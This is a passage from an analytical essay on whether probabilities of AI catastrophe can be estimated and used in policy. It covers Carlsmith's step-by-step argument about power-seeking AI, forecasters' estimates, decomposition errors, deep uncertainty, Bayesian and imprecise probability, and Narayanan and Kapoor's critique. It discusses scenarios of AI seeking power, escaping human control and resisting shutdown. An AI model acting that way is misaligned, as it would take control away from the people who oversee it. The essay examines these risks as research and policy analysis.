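| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
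| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Breaking the estimate into steps helps show where forecasters disagree. Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's, although the two give identical figures for steps 2, 3 and 4. Aschenbrenner's probability that the systems will be feasible by 2070 is lower by a factor of 2.6, his probability that humanity would lose power is half of Carlsmith's, and his probability that losing it would be a catastrophe is about half. Multiplied together, these three differences account for the roughly tenfold gap.

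Splitting an estimate into steps can also show where people with the same total disagree, which a survey of totals alone would not. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrive at 2 per cent, but Wallace mainly doubts that such systems will exist by 2070, while the engineer mainly doubts that they will do great damage. If both became certain that the systems will exist by then and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17 per cent and the engineer's to only 2.5 per cent.

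In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3 per cent, then decided his probability for the fourth step was too low and raised his estimate to about 4 per cent. The agreement is mildly reassuring because Carlsmith's figures could not have influenced Shah's, but both estimates use Carlsmith's steps.

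### Uncertain numbers in an accepted chain

If the steps are right and only their probabilities are in doubt, the uncertainty is parameter uncertainty, and multiplying the steps magnifies it. Six steps at 50 per cent each give an overall probability of 1.6 per cent, and six at 90 per cent give 53 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether a claim about the 2060s is 61 or 68 per cent likely, yet over six steps that difference moves the overall probability from 5 to 10 per cent.

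When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, his total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. Drawing the values at random from a range for each step narrowed the spread somewhat, because high values at some steps offset low ones at others. But as with the stacked safety factors for arsenic, the narrower spread is justified only if the errors are independent. Someone who overestimates how carefully companies will test AI is likely to be too optimistic about all of steps 3, 4 and 5.

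### Whether these are the right steps

A chain of steps can leave out other ways to reach the same outcome. This is model uncertainty, and better numbers for the steps would not reduce it. Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound even for the risk from power-seeking AI. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in step 2. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

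He also leaves out catastrophes that do not involve AI seeking power. Grey and Segerie list deliberate misuse by people, and systemic risks in which societies gradually become dependent on AI without any one system misbehaving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives gradual, permanent disempowerment its own branch. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans into five. In four of them a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself intends to kill, and in the fifth nobody does. People have to prevent all five to survive. If each had a 5 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent. Adding routes raises the overall probability of disaster, even though adding steps to any one route lowers it.

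Dependence between steps causes a different error. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. Each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance in the careful world and an 80 per cent chance in the careless one. An analyst who considers each step separately will give each a 50 per cent chance and multiply them to get 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is the average of 0.8 per cent (0.2 cubed) and 51.2 per cent (0.8 cubed), or 26 per cent. If the first step happens, the world is probably the careless one, so the chance of the second rises to 68 per cent. If the second happens too, the chance of the third rises to 76 per cent.

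Carlsmith's method allows for dependence between steps because he asks for the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities is valid, but people may not adjust them enough for the earlier steps. It is hard to judge how likely the next step is in an imagined world where developers have already ignored several warnings.

Critics also say that splitting a claim into many steps lowers the probability people give it, an error that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The number of steps would make no difference to someone with perfectly consistent beliefs. If she gave a claim a 40 per cent chance, she could split it into steps at 80 and 50 per cent and still get 40. But people often hesitate to call anything nearly certain. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that ten irrelevant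 conditions, each capped at 99 per cent out of humility, would cut an estimate by about a tenth.

To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote his argument in three steps, gave them 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He concedes that this is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. Nate Soares, another reviewer, also merged the later steps, but he gave the three that remained 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for a total of about 77 per cent. Kokotajlo, who was among those worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, gave six figures that multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall figure is 65 per cent. Carlsmith replies that using very few steps has the opposite danger, because it can hide how many things have to happen.

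Soares also objected that the chain should run towards survival, because humanity has to get several difficult things right and failing at any one of them could be fatal. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question because she has no idea will put the probability of catastrophe at 1.6 per cent if she is given six steps to catastrophe, but at 98.4 per cent if she is given six steps to survival. Carlsmith wrote versions about avoiding catastrophe, but they negate his original steps and so do not meet this objection. A fairer test would ask people to estimate both chains and check whether their probabilities of catastrophe and survival add up to 100 per cent. If they don't, the answer depends partly on how the steps are described.

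### Growiec and Prettner's two paths

Two economists allow for more than one route. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They use four probabilities:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, so that people can no longer interfere.
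- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the chance that, if its goals are good at first, it cannot correct them when they later prove harmful.

The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The first product covers AI whose goals are wrong from the beginning, and the second covers AI that goes wrong later. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the first path contributes 12.5 per cent and the second 6.25 per cent, so including the second path raises the total by half, even though none of the four probabilities has changed. Growiec and Prettner point out that the formula still omits accidents and deliberate misuse.

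Growiec and Prettner knew of nobody who had asked experts to estimate the four parts. Carlsmith's reviewers had judged some similar quantities, but with different definitions. Growiec and Prettner therefore made rough guesses for the parts that reproduce totals attributed to well-known people, and they warn readers not to attribute the guesses to those people. The table gives four of their examples.

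| Published total they tried to match | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher: 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: 10–25% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI: 10–20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% |

Many combinations of the four unknowns can produce the same total. The first two rows give nearly the same result, but if transformative AI arrived, the risk would be 37.5 per cent in the first row and remain 20 per cent in the second. The fit in the last row adds no evidence, because the economists chose the parts to produce it. The superforecasters' figure also covers only extinction, whereas the formula includes permanent disempowerment.

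The formula still serves its purpose, which is to sort out scenarios before asking how much society should pay to reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict p(doom), but a reader who saw only the table could easily mistake the decimals for findings.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Every estimate so far assumes that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

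P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety study calculates only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that risk is 1 in a million, the argument has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 per cent if it is flawed. The sound case contributes just under 1 in a million and the flawed case 10 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million. Most of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so calculating the study's figure more precisely would barely change the total.

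Flaws in arguments are common enough to matter when the estimated risk is very small. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine an argument of about 30 steps that put the risk of a particle collider destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

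They consider the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty too crude for this purpose and separate errors of theory, model and calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the relevant physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. An arithmetic error is neither a wrong model nor an unknown parameter, but it can matter as much as either. The Institute of Medicine's reversal of the two dioxin curves was also a mistake in reasoning rather than a gap in the science.

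The correction is largest for very small estimates such as Thorstad's, which is about 1 in 5 million, mainly because of his low figures for steps 3 and 5. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that Carlsmith's kind of argument needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, in which power is one of the shared intermediate goals, and finds that none of the leading defences establishes it. But the lack of a successful defence does not make the claim almost certainly false. If Thorstad's reasoning had a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1 per cent if it were, his total would be about 50 times as high, unless he had already allowed for such errors.

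Allowing for the chance that Carlsmith's argument is flawed can raise or lower his estimate of 5 per cent. If that chance is 30 per cent and the risk would then be 1 per cent, the overall estimate falls to 3.8 per cent. If the risk would instead be 20 per cent, because he has missed more dangerous routes to catastrophe, the estimate rises to 9.5 per cent. Carlsmith says he tried to include general doubts about his argument in his numbers, so applying the formula afterwards could count them twice.

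The formula does not supply P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument is flawed, and the flawed argument cannot help estimate it. Averaging the dioxin models left the same gap, because there was no curve for the possibility that none of them was right. A separate argument for the same conclusion can make the estimate depend less on this number. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Arguments about AI are unlikely to be that independent, and Carlsmith notes that the people he discusses these issues with most are "heavily selected" for concern about them.

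### Cyberattacks and measured capabilities

Researchers have more to measure when they study a narrower risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the annual losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. Scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks for AI systems, inform estimates of the number of attackers, their chance of success at each stage and the damage per successful attack. When several techniques must all work for an attack to succeed, the model multiplies their probabilities, much as Carlsmith does.

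Suppose 100 groups each attempt one attack a year. An attack has three necessary stages, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is 100 × 0.125 × $2 million, or $25 million a year. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 70 per cent, the expected loss rises to about $69 million. If it also doubles the number of groups, the expected loss is about $137 million.

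In a model like this, the benchmark scores are data, and records of past attacks could provide starting estimates of the number of attackers and the damage they do. But a score on a hacking exercise does not show how often a criminal with the same AI would break into a defended company, so somebody has to judge what success rate the score implies. The stages and the links between them are also assumptions, as the study acknowledges. In the example, the 50 per cent could come partly from experience, but the rise to 70 would be a judgment even if researchers had measured the AI's score exactly.

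The researchers used the model to estimate risk from the best AI then available and from an AI that reaches the top of their scale. Analysts can update the first estimate as new systems take the tests. But the scores cannot distinguish a system that can complete the hardest tasks from a much more capable one, so analysts have to use judgment to estimate any further increase in risk.

Cyberattacks also happen often enough to test the forecasts. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a model of large disasters against smaller, more frequent ones. If the model implied 25 successful attacks a year and investigators found 200, analysts would know the model was wrong, but not whether it had a wrong probability or omitted a type of attack. Even if the model passed this check, they would learn little about Carlsmith's fifth step, because counting ordinary break-ins, however many there are, doesn't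 measure how often one would grow into a permanent loss of human control.

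## Whether the AI estimates count as quantifiable uncertainty

Investigators can check a model of cyberattacks against each year's break-ins, but they have no record of AI systems permanently taking control from people. The published probabilities of catastrophe may still be rough estimates of an uncertain quantity, like the particle experts' answers, or they may belong under deep uncertainty, where the Institute of Medicine considers probabilistic methods "more limited in use". Which category fits depends on whether the people concerned lack agreement on a model, probabilities or values, and on whether research will produce that agreement before a decision is due.

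### How well the marks of deep uncertainty fit

Disagreement over models fits the AI estimates best. Isaac (2013), in *Model Uncertainty and Policy Choice*, uses the cane toad, an invasive species in Australia, to explain why such disagreements are hard to settle. Two ecologists who disagree about the toad's birth rate know which observations would bring them to agree. But a statistician might predict the toads' spread from their past movements, while a biologist predicts it from how far they leap and how long they are active each day. The statistician's model reproduces the past data, and the biologist's has the more plausible mechanism. If only one model predicts that toads will reach Perth, scientists have no agreed way to decide whether fit to past data or a plausible mechanism should count for more.

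People who expect advanced AI to remain a tool and people who expect it to become an agent have the same difficulty, with much less data. Parts of AI development follow known patterns. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe how a model's training error falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data. But developers cannot tell from this which abilities the model will gain. OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which earlier models had solved 2 per cent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years.

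Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, treats the problem as parameter uncertainty instead, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for the probability of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. The calculation combines conditional probabilities that are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. It is useful to someone who thinks those are the right conditions, but gives someone who expects a different route to catastrophe little reason to change their mind.

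The parties also disagree about probabilities. The estimates of the AI sceptics and the concerned specialists differed more than 160-fold, and weeks of argument barely changed them. Seeing how fast AI progresses by 2030 should resolve some of the disagreement, but probably not the part about how likely a catastrophe is once very capable systems exist.

Disputed values fit less well, because nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be terrible. But people's values do affect how much they would give up to prevent it. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. For someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today, this is worth as much as saving 8 million lives. For someone who also counts 100 trillion people who might live in the future, it is worth as much as saving 100 billion. Even if they agreed on every probability, they could disagree about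 the policy if it caused a loss of economic growth as bad as losing tens of millions of lives, but they would not disagree for this reason if the loss were small.

Whether research will help in time depends on the decision. Kolt and colleagues warn that by the time people understand what an AI system can do, it may be too late to intervene. They compare this with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone has complete information. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If they are right, restricting access to a new ability gives officials only those months to learn more. But a legislature that requires companies to report accidents can revise the rule every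 year as evidence comes in.

The parts of the question therefore fall into different classes.

| Part of the question | Main source of uncertainty | Is it deep? |
|---|---|---|
| How often an AI system succeeds at a hacking exercise | Parameter | No, because testers can measure it |
| How fast AI will progress by 2030 | Model and parameter | Only for decisions due before the evidence arrives |
| Whether very capable AI would seek power | Model | Yes, for most decisions due soon |
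| Whether people could regain control | Model | Yes, for most decisions due soon |
| How much to sacrifice to make extinction less likely | Disagreement about values | Yes, for costly policies |

Any overall probability of catastrophe has to combine the first four inputs, and the two about power and control seem to cause most of the disagreement. For most of the large decisions governments face now, the overall probability belongs under deep uncertainty, even though some of its inputs do not.

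### The warning about asking experts

This classification is a judgment, because the Institute of Medicine gives no operational test for deep uncertainty and says its boundary can shift over time. In doubtful cases, it suggests calculating expected utility and looking for options that do well in many scenarios. Both analyses cost money, so it advises first asking whether they are likely to affect the decision.

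The Institute of Medicine is firmer about expert elicitation, which it thinks is unlikely to be productive when key parties disagree about the model, the prior probabilities or the costs. The studies of AI forecasters support this if the aim is to agree on a number, but the forecasters did learn where they disagreed. The Institute of Medicine also repeats advice from 1990 that analysts should make uncertainty explicit partly to find out whether experts really disagree, and elicitation did this quite well for AI.

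The warning seems too broad because it also covers data collection. Evidence that AI systems resist being shut down would interest both sides, even if it barely reduced their disagreement.

### Why subjective probabilities need no record of past cases

The Institute of Medicine declined to choose between the schools of thought about what a probability is. The subjective, or Bayesian, school defines it as a person's degree of belief, so someone can assign a probability to an event that has never happened. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief by what people do. Suppose a traveller at a crossroads thinks she knows the way, and taking the right road is worth £10 more to her than taking the wrong one. If she would accept up to £2 worth of extra walking to ask for directions, she must think there is a 20 per cent chance that she is wrong, because 20 per cent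 of £10 is £2.

Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, because a person whose beliefs break those laws can be led to accept bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose one ticket pays £100 if an AI accident kills at least 50 people by 2031, and another pays £100 if no such accident happens. Ann is willing to buy or sell the first for £30 and the second for £80. A bookmaker sells her both for £110. Exactly one of them will pay, so she loses £10 whatever happens. If she had valued the tickets at £30 and £60, he could have bought both from her for £90 and collected £100.

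Ann can avoid this only if her prices add up to £100. Similar bets can guarantee her a loss if she breaks the other rules of probability, but no finite set of bets can do so if she follows them all. The argument requires only that Ann be willing to buy or sell at her stated prices, so it doesn't need a record of past accidents.

A ticket that pays out on human extinction is worthless to its holder, but someone who expects extinction can take the money now and repay it if people survive. Leaving interest aside, if Ann thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction this decade, she expects to break even by taking £100 now and repaying £125 at the end of the decade if people are still alive. A lender who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent expects to break even on a repayment of £100.10, so any repayment between the two amounts suits them both.

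In 1954 Savage derived probabilities from choices in general. He showed that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, she acts as if she assigned a single probability to each event and chose the option with the highest expected utility. One of his conditions is the *sure-thing principle*: if two options have the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them.

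Supporters of this view say that an official who refuses to give a probability still acts on one. Suppose she turns down a $10 billion measure that would halve the risk of a catastrophe she thinks would cost $100 trillion. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the measure saves an expected $50 trillion times p, which is more than $10 billion whenever p is above 0.02 per cent, so she is behaving as if the risk were lower than that. But she may doubt that the measure would work. Even if she expects it to work, her refusal sets only an upper limit on her probability, which could be 0.01 per cent or one in a billion.

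Isaac defends stating probabilities because doing so shows what people disagree about. Two officials who differ over a policy may disagree about how likely a bad outcome is, how bad it would be, or how much risk to tolerate. More data may help resolve the first disagreement, the second requires a moral argument, and the third may never be resolved. In his view, someone who invokes the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that the mere possibility of irreversible harm is a reason to act, hides which of these is in dispute.

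He accepts that a probability may rest only on personal judgment and consistency, but adds that people who start with different probabilities will converge if they see enough evidence. For AI, that could take a lot of evidence. Suppose independent warning signs appear, each ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. After three signs, a sceptic who started at 0.1 per cent is at 50 per cent, and a specialist who started at 20 per cent is at 99.6 per cent. The sceptic needs six signs to reach 99.9 per cent. The two also have to agree on what counts as a sign and how strong it is, which is hard for people with different models.

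### Keeping score

When people state their forecasts as numbers, we can also check who tends to be right. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, gives an example from the forecasting site Metaculus, where she worked. In December 2021 its users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34 per cent. They raised it to 45 per cent by 28 January 2022 and 70 per cent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The Brier scores for those forecasts, where lower is better, are 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09, so the first two did worse than a constant forecast of 50 per cent, which would score 0.25. One event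 proves little about the forecasters' accuracy, but President Biden's description of an invasion as a "distinct possibility" can't be scored at all because it doesn't give a probability.

Hickman also imagines two people who disagree about AI. The sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1 per cent. If the attack happened, he would raise his extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1 per cent of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his total. Hickman describes the update as tenfold, which would have been consistent, but it is a thousandfold. The inconsistency helps her case, because no reader could have caught it if the sceptic had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that an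 attack would worry him.

### Ellsberg's urn and the amount of evidence

Knight distinguished three sources of probability. Some probabilities follow from the structure of a game, such as the roll of a fair die, and others come from records, such as fires in similar buildings. He called the rest estimates, which people make when a case is too unusual to group with others. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who also published his theory in 1921, thought that some probabilities have no numerical value and that people cannot even rank all of them. He distinguished the balance of the evidence from its *weight*, which is roughly how much evidence there is.

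In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, devised a test that shows why weight might matter to a choice. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The table shows what four bets pay when someone draws a ball at random.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
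| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If they are maximising their chance of winning, the first preference means they expect fewer than 30 black balls. Bet 4 pays on exactly 60 balls, while bet 3 pays on the 30 red balls and the yellow ones, so the second preference means they expect fewer than 30 yellow balls. But there are 60 black and yellow balls together, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same in bets 1 and 2, and the same in bets 3 and 4.

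Bet 1 has a known one-third chance of winning, whereas bet 2's chance could be anything from zero to two-thirds. Savage's followers can call preferring bet 1 a mistake, but Ellsberg thought it reasonable to prefer a known chance to an unknown one. He found that some people kept to their choices after thinking about the conflict with Savage's axioms.

AI catastrophe is more like the black balls than the red ones, and the sure-loss argument doesn't help to count them. A sceptic who gives 0.12 per cent to catastrophe and 99.88 to its absence avoids a sure loss, but so does a specialist who gives 20 and 80, or someone who picks 7 per cent at random and gives 93 per cent to the alternative. Coherence requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but it doesn't make any of them informative about AI.

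### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments relying on these estimates, though not in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. In their view, a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, so a sceptic must be able to see where the number came from. They consider three possible sources for such a number, which closely match Knight's.

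An *inductive* estimate is based on similar past events, known as a reference class. For car insurers, accidents involving similar drivers are a good reference class. The choice is less clear for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has said that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

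A *deductive* estimate comes from a trusted model. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them. Scientists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Analysts have tried to predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less secure than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

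That leaves *subjective* estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record would not justify these, because a record of calling elections would not make us believe the same person's prediction of an alien landing. They also claim that scoring cannot reveal whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1 per cent. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which forecaster is better.

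That enormous figure depends on a setup in which only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1 per cent. A test made up of rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and her figures are right, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that none of the events happens. Scoring can therefore expose exaggerated risks when there are hundreds to score. But there are not hundreds of AI catastrophes, and accuracy about floods or bank failures may not carry over to AI, so the lack of a reference class is the stronger part of the argument.

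Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules infinitely penalize anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which may encourage forecasters to report the top of their range. Forecasters may also report the mean of their range, which a few high values can pull well above the median. This last reason is weaker, because an official comparing expected losses needs the mean. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

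If officials did use these forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI specialists. The 2025 check gave little support for that preference, because the two groups were about equally accurate on short-term questions.

### Replies and later versions

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), a podcast episode, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. But they had explicitly rejected the view that unique events have no probabilities, which is the view this criticism would answer well. A Bayesian can show that an official is entitled to a degree of belief, but this doesn't show why anyone else should accept a law based on it.

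Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the figures partly because a repeat of the 2022 tournament might produce different ones. Hickman sees such change as a benefit, because a crowd's forecast should move as evidence arrives. But while a higher figure after a serious accident is informative, a difference caused by rewording the question, as in the AI Impacts surveys, is not. Hickman also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own when they call some risks negligible and say that restricting AI development would probably make catastrophe more likely.

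A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the same point. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. This objection seems right, because if nobody can defend an estimate of 10 per cent, nobody can defend one of 0.001 per cent either, and a weak case for restrictions is not evidence that restrictions do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say, without giving a number, that one policy is more likely to backfire than another, but they need to justify that ranking.

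*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) restates the argument and broadens it. It argues that even with a reliable probability, an official would not know whether some policies help or hurt. Limiting who can obtain powerful AI might keep it from criminals, or it might leave society dependent on a few systems with the same weaknesses. The paper also questions whether anyone can measure the harm of violating the principle that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of contested beliefs. In the terms of the 2003 definition, this extends the argument from disputed probabilities to disputed models of policy and disputed values.

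*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts a society that can adapt to surprises with "the false comfort of prediction". A 2026 essay by the same writers does not discuss probability estimates. It argues that a measure needs stronger justification when it responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. Their position has become easier to defend because it now depends less on whether forecasts are reliable.

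### A range of probabilities instead of one

*Imprecise probability* is a middle position, in which a person uses a set of probabilities, often an interval, when a single number would be too precise. Suppose someone's interval for AI catastrophe runs from 0.1 to 20 per cent, and a ticket pays £100 if the catastrophe happens. Assuming the ticket could pay out, she would buy it for up to 10p, sell it for £20 or more, and not trade at prices in between. The bookmaker cannot trap her, because he relied on Ann being willing to buy and sell at the same price. The sure-loss argument therefore rules out inconsistent numbers, but it doesn't show that everybody must have an exact probability.

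To choose, she can use a well-known rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. She works out each option's expected value under every probability in her set, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This explains the choices many people make with Ellsberg's urn. The chance of black is anywhere from 0 to two-thirds, so the lowest expected value is $0 for bet 2, compared with $33 for bet 1. It is $33 for bet 3 and $67 for bet 4, so the rule selects bets 1 and 4.

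Suppose an AI catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, and a safety measure costs 20 and halves the chance of it.

| Probability without the measure | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 20.5 |
| 4% | 40 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 120 |

The measure is worthwhile at any probability above 4 per cent, a threshold that lies inside the interval. The worst expected loss is 200 without the measure and 120 with it, so an official following the rule would adopt it. An official with a pooled estimate of 10.05 per cent would also adopt it, but one who had pooled the same two opinions into 1.6 per cent would not. Using the interval avoids the need to choose between pooling rules.

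This is less extreme than the maximin rule, which ignores probabilities. Maximin would reject the measure because, if a catastrophe happened even with the measure in place, the total loss would be 1,020 instead of 1,000.

One drawback is that the result depends only on the top of the interval. If the top falls from 20 per cent to 3, the worst expected loss is 30 without the measure and 35 with it, so the rule rules out the measure. Lowering the bottom from 0.1 per cent to one in a billion changes nothing. In a case like this, the rule leads to the same choice as letting the most worried adviser decide, so the dispute becomes one about who counts as a credible adviser. The interval used here runs roughly from the sceptics' median to the concerned specialists' median, so it probably leaves out the most extreme estimates in both groups.

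Evidence can also widen an interval. The imaginary test result from the pooling example raised estimates of 0.1 and 20 per cent to about 1 and 71 per cent. This would widen the interval from about 20 percentage points to about 70, even though the person had learned something important.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different problem in 2010. Suppose somebody offers our cautious bettor a ticket for £10 that pays £100 if the event happens. If the event's probability is 0.1 per cent, the ticket is worth only 10p, so she refuses. He then offers her a ticket for £85 that pays £100 if the event does not happen. If the event's probability is 20 per cent, this ticket is worth £80, so she refuses again. But the two tickets together cost £95 and are certain to pay £100. She has turned down a sure profit of £5 by judging each offer separately. She could avoid this if she knew both offers were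 coming, but governments often make related decisions years apart and in different departments.

She could adopt a weaker rule and reject an option only if some other option does better under every probability in her set. The most worried adviser would then no longer determine the decision alone, but in the example this rule rejects neither option. An interval probably describes what people know about AI catastrophe more accurately than a single figure, but its ends need as much justification as the single figure would, and people can also disagree about the rule for using it.

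### Stating a number, checking it and acting on it

People arguing over these estimates often conflate three questions: whether a person can state a probability, whether anyone can check it, and whether it can justify a policy on its own. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage answer only the first. People can state probabilities of AI catastrophe, or intervals if they prefer, and doing so helps them find inconsistencies and compare views.

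Only parts of the question can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones because these can be checked, but they warn that making a question checkable can make it unimportant. In 2024 over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which the question defined as performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the exams could not show whether AI would replace workers, let alone whether it would threaten humanity.

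No probability could justify a policy by itself, even if everybody accepted it. People react to the same figure very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put her probability of catastrophe at 15 per cent and called herself an optimist, but Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. The particle experts' estimates were useful to the EPA because it combined them with a specific reduction in pollution and a value for each death avoided.

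Officials also need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which the usual survey question doesn't cover. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 5 per cent without regulation and 1 per cent with it, and that there is a 90 per cent chance that governments will regulate. Her overall estimate is 1.4 per cent. An official who mistakes this for the risk without regulation, which she puts at 5 per cent, may decide that regulation is unnecessary.

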